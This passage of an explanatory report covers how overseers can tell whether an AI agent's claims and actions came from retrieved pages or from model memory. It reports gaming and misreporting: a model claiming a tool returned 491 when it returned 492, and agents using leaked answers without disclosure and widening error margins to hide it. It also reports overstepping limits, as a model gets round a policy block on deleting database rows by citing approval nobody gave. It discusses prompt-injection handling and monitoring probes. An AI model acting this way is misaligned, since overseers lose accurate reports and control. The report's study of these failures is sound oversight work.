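M fell substantially for pictures, so these blocks had been promoting the remembered answer. It changed much less for names, either because the blocks recalled less about a named subject to begin with or because the false statement had suppressed the recall.

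To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers next blocked attention from the subject's name to the false statement, and the models shifted strongly towards the remembered answer. When they repeated the block but restored the feed-forward outputs to their values from the normal run, the shift largely disappeared, so the statement had worked mainly by changing what the feed-forward blocks added.

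Blocking attention made little difference for pictures. Paraselli and colleagues think this is because the model takes more layers to work out who or what a picture shows, so the suppression comes too late. Putting more visual information in the context reduced the gap, but asking the model to reason step by step barely did. An agent that browses using screenshots might rely on memory more than one that reads the page's text, though the study didn't test agents.

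The result for names is relevant to the Harry Morgan case because, if an agreeing page suppressed recall in the same way, the answer would come largely from the page even though the model could have recalled it. But Paraselli and colleagues measured suppression caused by contradictions, and a page that confirms a fact may not suppress recall of it.

Switching off feed-forward blocks at one name is also the closest thing to deleting a memory for a single run. The method is crude because the same blocks may help the model understand the name, so the model might give an unrelated answer without them. Paraselli and colleagues checked for this and found it rare in their tests.

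### Scoring the context and memory in one answer

Patching experiments need carefully matched prompts, but an overseer usually has just one ordinary answer to examine. Two methods from 2024 try to use the model's internals to infer where such an answer came from.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues developed MIRAGE, in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, to produce citations without asking the model for them. It first compares the model's predictions for each token of the answer with and without the retrieved passages:

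shift = KL(p with passages ‖ p without passages)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move further apart. MIRAGE selects the tokens with large shifts. For each one, it uses gradients to estimate which words in the passages made the model write that token rather than the one it would otherwise have written. It then cites the passages that contain those words.

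MIRAGE avoids post-rationalization in the usual sense because the model never chooses what to cite. But its first step is still a deletion test, so it may cite nothing for a fact the model read in a passage if the model's internal knowledge also contains that fact.

*ReDeEP* (2024), by Sun, Zang and colleagues, measures the model's use of memory separately instead of inferring it from how little the passages influence the output. One score measures how close in meaning the token being written is to the passage words that selected attention heads attend to. The other uses the logit lens to measure how much selected feed-forward blocks change the predicted token. ReDeEP flags a probable hallucination when the first score is low and the second is high.

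Having two scores helps because both can be high when the model uses both sources. But ReDeEP is designed to detect statements that the passages don't support, and it could do that well without identifying the source of a supported statement. Feed-forward blocks recall facts, but they also help the model interpret the page and form grammatical sentences, so a large change in the prediction from these blocks doesn't prove that the content came from training.

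Later work uses these internal signals in other ways. The attribution method AT2 learns from deletions which attention heads are reliable, while other researchers try to change how much a model relies on each source. Paraselli and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Jin and colleagues shifted a model's preference by removing attention heads, and a 2026 study in which An and colleagues removed neurons holding stored knowledge in models that process images.

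### The tool that returned 492

In the studies above, models answered short factual questions. Anthropic has applied internal methods to models using tools, and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's testing. The most informative case for source attribution is in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

In automated tests, when a tool returned a wrong or surprising result, the model had sometimes claimed that the tool returned the expected one. In one test, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491 and the tool returned 492, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491.

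Comparing the report with the log is enough to show that the report was false. To find out why the model had written it, Anthropic first used a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks a model's vectors down into features, each ideally representing one concept. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. The first analysis found active features related to bugs and deception, which raised the possibility that the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

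Anthropic then computed an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to the output and how they influenced each other. It showed two mechanisms competing to determine the number. One drew on the tool's result, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active, and the other on the user's message, where a feature for "ends in 91" was active. The model had worked out the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, it attended to that earlier calculation, which outweighed the tool's result.

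The model calculated the number 491 rather than getting it from the tool or recalling it as a fact. It used skills stored in its weights and details from the user's message, and wrote nothing down at the time. A search for the number's first appearance would find it in the final report and correctly label it model-originated, but wouldn't show when the model calculated it. Running the model without the tool might show that it could solve the problem, while the graph is evidence that it had already solved it in this run and that the result affected what it wrote.

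The same graph suggests that if the tool had correctly returned 491, both mechanisms would presumably have favoured the same digits. The report would then have been true, and nobody would have had reason to ask how much of it came from the tool.

#### The deception features

Features for deception, false information and deliberate errors became active after the model wrote 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe internal activations in words. For the token after the number, its description included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, the model wrote questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

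Anthropic concludes that the model substituted the number because it attended to its earlier calculation, then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own report as misleading. The timing supports this explanation of the substitution, because activity on later tokens can't have caused an earlier token. But the timing doesn't rule out an intention that the graph failed to capture.

The second part is harder to establish. By then the context contained both the tool's actual output, 492, and a claim that the tool had returned 491. A feature that represents false statements should activate on this text no matter who wrote it. Its activity is good evidence that the model detected the mismatch, but weak evidence that the model intended to mislead the user. Detection is still useful for oversight, because a monitor could respond to it by comparing the report with the log.

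A feature's name can also suggest more than its activity supports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a "fraud/deception" feature that often became active when users asked the model to play a human character. In one example, it became active while a user was practising customer-service calls, though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic suggests the model may have been checking whether the role was deceptive, but could not rule out that the model considered it deceptive.

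#### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph is a simplified model of the computation. Its features don't reproduce the original activity exactly, and the difference appears in the graph as unexplained error. Researchers also prune weak connections to make the graph readable. The version Anthropic first described in 2025 treats each head's attention pattern as fixed and traces the information that flows through the head.

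This last simplification matters for the 492 case, where the result depended on which part of the text the model attended to. A graph of this kind can show that information from the user's message outweighed information from the tool, but not why the model attended to the message at all when it was supposed to report the tool's output.

### Search results that the model left out

The Opus 4.5 system card describes a case closer to web browsing. An early version of the model searched for recent progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. The testing system invented the search results, which were news reports that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model had been told that the user would not see the raw results. It didn't mention the reports and summarised progress in the field from its internal knowledge, as if the summary came from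 the search.

A feature related to prompt injection was active on the search results, and another for ignoring prompt injections activated before the response began. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model had learned the behaviour from training tasks that taught it to disregard suspicious tool results. Features for "holding back one's true thoughts" and "fake explanations" were also active. When Anthropic had the model write analyses of the conversation in another voice, the model noted in 12 of 30 that the response could seem uncooperative or deceptive.

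The content of this answer came from memory, but the search results probably influenced it by leading the model to treat them as unreliable. If the results had been ordinary, the model might well have summarized them instead. Measuring that influence would require rerunning the search with believable reports about the same subject, because the features show only what was active at the time.

Anthropic also monitored these features in a random sample of training runs and found the same pattern in a number of them. In one, the model silently ignored an injected instruction to write in capitals. That may be the right response to an injected instruction, but if a model silently discards a true report because it looks suspicious, the user gets stale information that appears to come from a search.

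### Leaked answers and imagined permission

Later system cards contain related cases. In one that Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a task whose answer was in database records it had instructions not to read. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad query that returned the answer. The model submitted the value without saying where it came from, and widened the stated margin of error so that the answer would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

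No concerning features were active when the model wrote the query, and Anthropic infers that the leak was accidental. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. The log and the model's own reasoning already showed where the number came from, so the internal evidence mainly helps with judging intent. It is limited evidence even for that, because the absence of concerning features covers only the concepts Anthropic was monitoring.

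The same investigation showed that an active feature may inhibit the action it accompanies. In another run, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When Anthropic strongly amplified the feature, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead. The feature's activity alone therefore didn't show whether it was promoting or inhibiting the search.

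Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short description. In one run, a policy block stopped the model from deleting rows in a production database. The model considered handing the job back to the user, then used a workaround. Just before it acted, the descriptions suggested that it believed the user had approved, although the record contains no approval. A search through the pages and the user's messages would have missed this apparent basis for the action.

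The Opus 5 analysis also found cases in which the model invented facts while its internal state represented them as inventions. If this signal proved reliable, it would help distinguish facts the model remembered from facts it made up, which look the same in the record.

These descriptions need corroboration because they are model output too. Anthropic warns that such tools can invent details of the context, and it gives more weight to a concept that recurs across several tokens. Monitoring systems had already flagged the Opus 5 transcripts, and most came from an early version of the model, so they show that a pattern exists but not how common it is.

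Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reports both imagined approval and awareness of fabrication. It gets a rate from a behavioural test, in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions had leaked into files it could read, then checked whether its final message disclosed the source. The model used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. The test needed no access to the model's internals because the experimenters knew where the answer was.

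### Finding the decision to call a tool

Some researchers have looked for the internal state that precedes a tool call instead of explaining the call afterwards. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, October 2026) studied this mainly in Qwen3-8B. With its reasoning mode off, this model begins every tool call with a special marker, so its first token shows whether it will call a tool.

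The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. A request to "write" a function led to a tool call, while a request to "discuss" it led to a text reply. They kept only pairs in which the verb made this difference, and set aside 200 of the 500 pairs for testing. Patching the layer 24 vector from the end of the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt at the same point produced a tool call in every test pair.

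They next averaged the difference between the two vectors over the other 300 pairs. Adding this average, which they call the tool-call vector, to the "discuss" prompts raised the marker's mean logit from 25.11 to 32.50. The "write" prompts had a mean logit of 32.28, so the normalised effect was

(32.50 − 25.11) / (32.28 − 25.11) = 1.03

So the vector accounted for the whole difference between the two kinds of prompt. Subtracting it from the "write" prompts had an effect of 1.04 in the opposite direction.

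It also worked on tasks other than coding, though less completely in long conversations. The researchers adjusted the vector's length only for the search, database and email tasks.

| Setting | Calls produced by adding the vector (%) | Calls stopped by subtracting it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, database and email requests | 100 | 100 |
| Telecom tasks with many turns and tools | 70.0 | 36.7 |
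| Requests without an explicit action verb | not reported | 93.1 |

A random vector of the same length changed at most 1.5% of the decisions in the telecom tasks, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. The lower figures on those tasks are probably a better guide to agents, whose contexts contain earlier calls and results, but they still come from a model that decides without reasoning first.

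#### Reading the decision with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a model's activations without changing them. In *Beyond the Black Box* (May 2026), Tatsat and Shater trained two kinds of probe on an agent's activations just before each action. One predicts whether the next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the tool call is low, medium or high risk.

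The researchers worked with GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on records of tool-using agents. They cut each record off before the next action, averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens, and broke the averages down into features with sparse autoencoders. The probe then calculates

P(tool needed) = σ(w·z + b)

where z is the list of feature values, w and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the sum to a probability. The tool-need probe was the stronger and more stable of the two. Probes trained on the raw activations predicted better than those trained on features, but Tatsat and Shater chose features because a person can inspect which ones triggered a warning.

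The training labels came from the correct next action in the records, so the probe learned to recognise situations that call for a tool, which is slightly different from detecting that the model is about to call one. This difference can be useful because an overseer could investigate when the probe indicates that a tool is needed but the agent answers without one. However, the probe might succeed by detecting the wording of a request, which the model represents whether or not that wording affects its decision to call a tool.

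Tatsat and Shater also removed the most informative features and measured how the probe's prediction changed. As they acknowledge, this shows which features the probe depends on but doesn't establish that those features control the model's tool calls. Showing that would require changing the features while the model writes.

#### Changing the decision

In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) studied seven models with up to 9 billion parameters, which had to choose between calling a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. They trained a classifier to recognise likely mistakes from the model's activations, then added a correcting vector when it detected one.

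The classifier's accuracy stayed level across the middle layers while the effect of steering dropped sharply. A decision can therefore be easy to read from a layer's activations even when changing them has little effect on it. Patching or steering, unlike a probe, tests whether the model uses the information.

Steering could also replace one mistake with another. In 87 cases, Qwen3-8B called a tool when it should have declined. Steering changed 52 of these decisions, 38 to the correct action and 14 to a different wrong one. In Phi-3.5, it produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, but when applied to 93 decisions that were already correct, it made 52 of them wrong.

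#### What prompted the call

Even a reliable signal that an agent is about to search would not show why it is searching. The model may lack a fact, the user may have asked for sources, or the last page may have suggested another query. All of these could lead to the same internal state just before the call. The tool-call vector also doesn't indicate what the query will contain. Adding it might make an agent search, but wouldn't show whether the agent typed "Linda Lingle" from memory or from a page.

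Sometimes the main cause of an agent's action is its prompt, rather than its internal knowledge or retrieved content. Gong and colleagues found that neutral requests led to a tool call with an average probability of 0.85, and traced this tendency to the instructions surrounding the request. The template that specifies the format of a tool call was enough to bring the probability close to one, and removing it nearly eliminated calls. Verbs such as "discuss" suppressed the tendency. Some agents may search for things they already know because their prompts make searching the default.

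To find the cause of a particular call, an overseer would have to vary the possible causes and measure the agent's internal state each time. This is counterfactual replay with a different outcome measure. For example, the overseer could replace a page and measure how far the agent's activations moved along the tool-call vector, even if the agent searched both times. Because this measure is continuous, it might detect an influence too small to change the decision. None of these studies used the vector this way.

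### Whether the explanations predict anything

An explanation of where an action came from implies a prediction about what would happen if the source were different. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* tested such predictions. A predictor (Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments) read a transcript and estimated whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change a certain behaviour. The researchers then tested the edit. Predictors with interpretability tools did no better than those without them.

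This is a serious result for anyone who hopes to replace replays with internal readings, though the readings still have some value. The transcript alone can give a predictor a great deal of information, which leaves the tools little to add, and some questions are not about prompt edits. For example, a transcript wouldn't show the hidden calculation of 491. But if an attribution graph or a set of features suggests that a page caused an action, confirming it still requires changing the page and running the agent again.

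Most people who oversee agents can't use these methods. Patching, probes and attribution graphs require access to a model's activations, which the developers of the leading closed models don't provide to customers. Outside researchers mostly study open models, often much smaller ones, and the ParaConflict results give little reason to expect a head's role to carry over from one setting to another. Outsiders studying Claude depend on the cases Anthropic chooses to publish, and can't check a feature's label or recompute a graph.

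## Combining the tests to oversee a browsing agent, and where they fall short

Few overseers can examine a model's activations, but many have the agent's record, and some can run the agent again. These two kinds of access are enough for most of the tests. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the least access, because they are quick enough to apply to every claim and often make a longer test unnecessary.

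### A working order

The table lists the tests in the order an overseer could use them. The costs are rough estimates for a single claim.

| Question | Test | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent receive the cited page? | Look for the page in the log | Record | Almost nothing |
| Where did the content first appear? | Search the record from the beginning | Record with unedited tool results | A text search, plus a model call to catch paraphrases |
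| Does the page support the claim? | Compare the claim with the text the agent received | Record | One model call or a few minutes' reading |
| Could the agent have known it anyway? | Closed-book test | The same model with its tools off | Ten to twenty short calls |
| Did the page change what the agent did? | Replay with the page replaced, then with one value changed | The same model, a saved state and saved pages | A dozen or more runs per version, even for a large effect |
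| What was happening inside the model? | Probes, patching or attribution graphs | Weights | Specialist work |

An overseer can automate the first three tests and run them on a whole report. The closed-book test is worth adding for important claims, and replay for the few where someone needs to know the cause. Early results show which later tests are worth running. If the log shows that the agent never received the cited page, there is no point in replaying the run with that page altered. If the page doesn't support the claim, someone has to correct the claim or the citation, wherever the claim came from.

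The table omits knowledge-conflict experiments and the planting test because they show how an agent usually behaves, not what happened in a particular run. An overseer would run them when adopting or updating an agent.

Probes come last because they need access to the model's weights, but once trained they are quick enough to run before every action. Tatsat and Shater suggest that a monitor could use their probes to let an action through, send it for review, run it in an isolated environment or block it.

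The overseer can stop testing when another test wouldn't change what they do next. If the source is still unclear, reporting "undetermined" with the reason is better than guessing. Even in link checking, Rao and colleagues' automated check left 10–20% of addresses marked "unknown" because of paywalls, blocked requests and unclear server responses.

When the tests show that memory alone or the page alone would have been enough, the report should give that as a definite result rather than "undetermined".

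### One claim, step by step

Suppose an agent writes a briefing on tidal power. It states that a plant at Orrin Sound has a capacity of 240 megawatts and cites the operator's website. The plant and all the results below are invented.

The log shows that the agent opened the operator's page at step 6, and the saved copy gives the capacity as 240 megawatts, so the agent received a page that supports its claim. But the agent had already written "probably around 240 MW" in its reasoning at step 3, before any tool result contained the figure. The model also gives the same figure in 14 of 20 attempts with its tools off, so this looks like post-rationalization so far.

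The overseer then removes the figure from every other saved page and replays the run from just before step 6. The agent states the figure in 19 of 20 runs with the original page and in 5 of 20 with an unrelated page of the same length. In the other 15 runs with the unrelated page, it leaves the capacity out or writes that it couldn't confirm it. The difference is 70 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41 to 84.

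Both tests can be right, even though the search of the record now points to memory and the replay points to the page. The number came from the model, and the agent published it because the page confirmed it. The citation even counts as faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, because the page affected whether the agent made the claim.

The overseer could word the finding like this:

> The 240 MW figure first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and the model can usually give it without searching. The cited page also states the figure. The agent included it in 19 of 20 replays with that page and in 5 of 20 with an unrelated page. The agent most likely recalled the figure and included it because the page confirmed it. We did not check whether the figure is correct.

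"The agent took the figure from the operator's website" and "the agent added the citation afterwards" would both be shorter but wrong. If nobody had saved the agent's state, the finding could include only its first two sentences and a statement that the page's effect on the claim is undetermined.

The replays also don't show what the agent would have done if the operator's page had been wrong. Running the agent again with 210 on the page would show whether it questions the page or adopts the new number.

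### How often a flag is right

An overseer with thousands of claims to check will probably use an automated test to find the ones that came from memory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 cited claims came from memory, and that the test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | From memory | From a page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
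| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags (about 30%) are correct, because even a small error rate produces many false flags when most claims come from pages. The test is more reliable when it doesn't flag a claim, since only 10 of the 865 unflagged claims (1.2%) came from memory. For an agent that drew half its claims from memory, the same test would give 400 true flags and 50 false ones, so 89% of the flags would be correct.

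If a second test on the flagged claims had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 32 of the 40 true flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so 77% of the remaining flags would be right. Real tests are unlikely to be this independent. For example, a closed-book test and a deletion test will both point to memory when the model knows a fact but took it from the page.

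Errors also add up over a long run. If a method labels each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it labels all 30 steps of a run correctly is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

To raise that chance to 90%, the method would need to be about 99.6% accurate on each step. Errors probably cluster, because a name with the wrong label at step 4 may keep that label every time the agent reuses it. At the same average accuracy, clustering produces more runs with no errors but also more runs with many. Either way, examining the few steps behind an important claim or action is safer than relying on a complete map of the run.

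Overseers rarely know the real error rates. *AgentTrails* (2026), which describes a system that uses an agent's log to reconstruct how its steps depended on each other, notes that no benchmark with known answers exists for judging such reconstructions. The survey of agent tracing by Wang and colleagues likewise found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to action. An overseer can estimate the error rates locally by putting invented facts on some pages, letting the agent find them, and counting how often the method identifies the right source.

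### Pages and models that change

Replays are hard to control on the live web. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a study of how to evaluate web agents, lists location, time of day and temporary server changes among the things that make two runs differ.

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) measured how quickly tool results change. It repeated the tool calls from 246 recorded runs on live services, and only 33% of the 938 completed calls gave identical results. Nearly all the others still worked but returned something different. Services for software developers gave the same results 90% of the time, while scholarly and government sources that rank search results did so only 19–25% of the time. Identical output is a strict standard, since some differences won't matter to the agent. Still, an overseer who repeats last month's search may be testing the agent on different evidence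 without seeing any error message.

Saved pages avoid this, but only for requests that someone recorded. In the replays by Kamiński and colleagues, a call that doesn't closely match a recorded one returns an error. If a browsing agent reads an altered page, then gets such an error and gives up, the overseer may attribute the change in behavior to the page instead of the missing recording.

The model can change as well. *NovaFabric* (2026), which documents a tool for recording agent runs, warns that providers update hosted models, so running the same prompt a month later is a new experiment. The tool can re-run an agent with saved model and tool responses, but because the model's responses are saved, this can't show how it would react to a different page. In the tool's experimental counterfactual replay mode, if a user replaces a model response, the re-run agent receives the replacement, but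 if they replace a tool result, only the stored output changes. Someone who swapped a web page this way and saw the agent behave as before could easily conclude that the page had no influence, even though the agent never received the new one.

### Summaries and saved notes

As *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, an agent that replaces older text with a prose summary loses the links between a tool's output, the decision it informed and the action that followed.

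Summaries also add content. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from an agent working with simulated apps. Of the 26,881 entries, 17.9% had no support in any tool output or earlier summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for outstanding tasks. In one case, a user asked the agent to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

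These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the model that judged the entries applied a strict standard for counting them as supported. On the other hand, an entry copied from an earlier summary counted as supported even if it was unsupported in that summary.

Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 runs, that action was based on an entry in the agent's summary, and in 25 of those, the tool outputs either contradicted the entry or did not support it. Such an action comes from an inference the model made while summarising, which the agent later treated as fact. An overseer can detect this only by checking the summary against the original text.

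Notes saved between sessions cause a similar problem over a longer period. Developers usually call these notes the agent's memory, but a tool loads them into the context as text. Suppose an agent guesses a figure in March and saves it as a note. When the agent loads the note in June, the figure first appears in a tool result, so a search of the June session's record labels the agent's guess as retrieved content. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) argues that plain-text notes lose the distinction between what an agent observed and what it inferred.

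Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this loss with seven ways of writing notes and seven models. They put each claim into two versions of a conversation, one where the user stated it and one where it came only from a less authoritative source, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes made the weaker source look more authoritative than it was. This happened in 17.8% of cases on average. The remaining combination avoided the error only by leaving out all 350 claims from weaker sources.

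The problem seems fixable. When the researchers required models to keep the claim, 55.8% of the notes overstated its authority. The share fell to 9.9% when they also told the models to record who had said it, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. In a separate test, automatic labels showing whether a claim came from the user, the assistant or a tool reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The labels did not reduce the task success rate, although it was only about 40%. A browsing agent would also need a link from each note to the page or reasoning behind it.

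### When the test changes the agent

An altered page can look odd enough to change how an agent behaves. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 ignored search results that resembled an attack. Replaying a task with such a page could wrongly suggest that the agent ignores search results in general.

A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. To check for this in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated some of its behavioural audits while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. Most overseers can't do that, but they can keep their edits believable and use a reworded page as a control.

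### Pages that leak the answer

A page can support an agent's claim and cause the agent to make it, but the claim may still not show what it is supposed to show. For example, an agent that finds a page containing a benchmark's answers may answer correctly and cite the page faithfully, but its score no longer measures how well it can research a question.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving the software that looks for unintended solutions. For the single-agent score, it found three more cases and marked them wrong, lowering the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the version with several agents, it found 11 cases, blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. Eight of the answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

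Both corrections are tiny, but the second is useful for attribution because it worked like a counterfactual replay. By marking all 11 as wrong, Anthropic would have treated every leak as necessary for the correct answer, and the new runs suggest that most weren't. The agents may still have used the leaks in the original runs.

Leaks can matter much more on older benchmarks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested agents on medical questions, many of which have been copied onto study websites and forums. Their main agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the question sets. It answered 97.5% of those correctly, compared with 84.4% when its searches had found only web addresses related to a benchmark. The questions may have differed in difficulty, so the leaks may not explain the whole gap.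 On another benchmark, their leak detector found 83.3% of the leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms, though it flagged only ten search steps.

Answers can also leak through training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi-K3.1-Pro had to calculate the radioactivity of a food sample. The model referred to an instruction that was not in the task or any earlier tool result, used it to choose a formula, and submitted a value that passed the hidden test. The model may have learned the instruction from leaked test material or invented a rule that happened to work.

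Attribution helps here because the two kinds of leak need different fixes. If the answer came from a page, the evaluator can block that page and rerun the question, but if it came from training, the evaluator needs a new question.

### What reviewers do with sources

Attribution helps people only if they look at it, and studies so far suggest that many don't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Hover and click rates on references were below 25% for every system, but the students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The study is small, and its chatbots date from 2025.

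*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that some people who trusted a search chatbot checked its answers by asking the same chatbot. Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described overseeing agents with spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. A label showing that the price first appeared in the agent's own writing would have shown participants which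 number to check.

In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries of what the agent had done. When the answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 52% of the time with linked citations, 39% with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

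The third study added the list of requirements, with links to evidence, to the full record. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider a meaningful improvement. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. The display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong, so some of the reassuring green ticks were based only on the agent's own account.

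In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) had more success by giving reviewers a model that could search the record for them. They inserted errors into a paper written by a research agent and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the agent's full record and an "audit agent" that answered questions about it. The reviewers with the audit agent found an average of 3.5 inserted errors, compared with 0.25 for the others. Of the 33 problems reported by the reviewers with the audit agent, 14 matched an inserted error, compared with 1 of the 21 reported by the others.

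The test favoured the group with the record, because the inserted errors misrepresented results in the code or logs. That group also had the audit agent, so the study can't show which of the two helped. In a separate automated test, a model looked for false claims in reports by the same research agent. Its F1 score was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. These results suggest that a well-organised record can be very valuable for audits, although Tatsat and Shater rate logs as having low value, based on a qualitative comparison.

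The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session, it reported a statistical error, then withdrew the claim when the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. A reviewer who accepted its findings without checking them would have introduced an error.

### One signal or false assurance

Attribution is useful in safety work because it finds certain problems quickly and helps to repair them. It can expose a claim with no source in the record, or an action the agent took because of instructions on a page. The operator can then block the page and look for other runs in which the agent read it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, an audit agent traced some suspicious data to test answers that the research agent had downloaded despite instructions to avoid them, and identified when the download happened. The researchers returned to a checkpoint before the download, tightened the agent's restrictions and continued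 from there.

Knowing the source of a claim doesn't show that the claim is true, since web pages and the model's memory can both be wrong. It also doesn't show that the agent used good judgement, because a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, as the survey by Wang and colleagues points out. Intent is even harder to determine. When Anthropic looked inside the model that reported 491 instead of 492, it could explain where the number came from better than it could establish whether the model meant to mislead.

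The case against relying on attribution is that people may mistake a clean result for approval. A poisoned page that clearly states a falsehood could pass every test in the table, because the agent received the page, the page supports the claim, and it changed what the agent wrote. A more convincing page would make the attribution look better. This is more worrying because participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers when they had more evidence to look at.

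This is a good argument against using attribution to clear an agent's work, but attribution can still help an operator choose what to check. A figure flagged as unsupported is worth checking even if only 30% of such flags are right, because the check usually takes a few minutes. If an agent is about to send money or delete files, the operator should separately check whether the page is reliable and whether the user authorised the action, even when the source of the action is clear.
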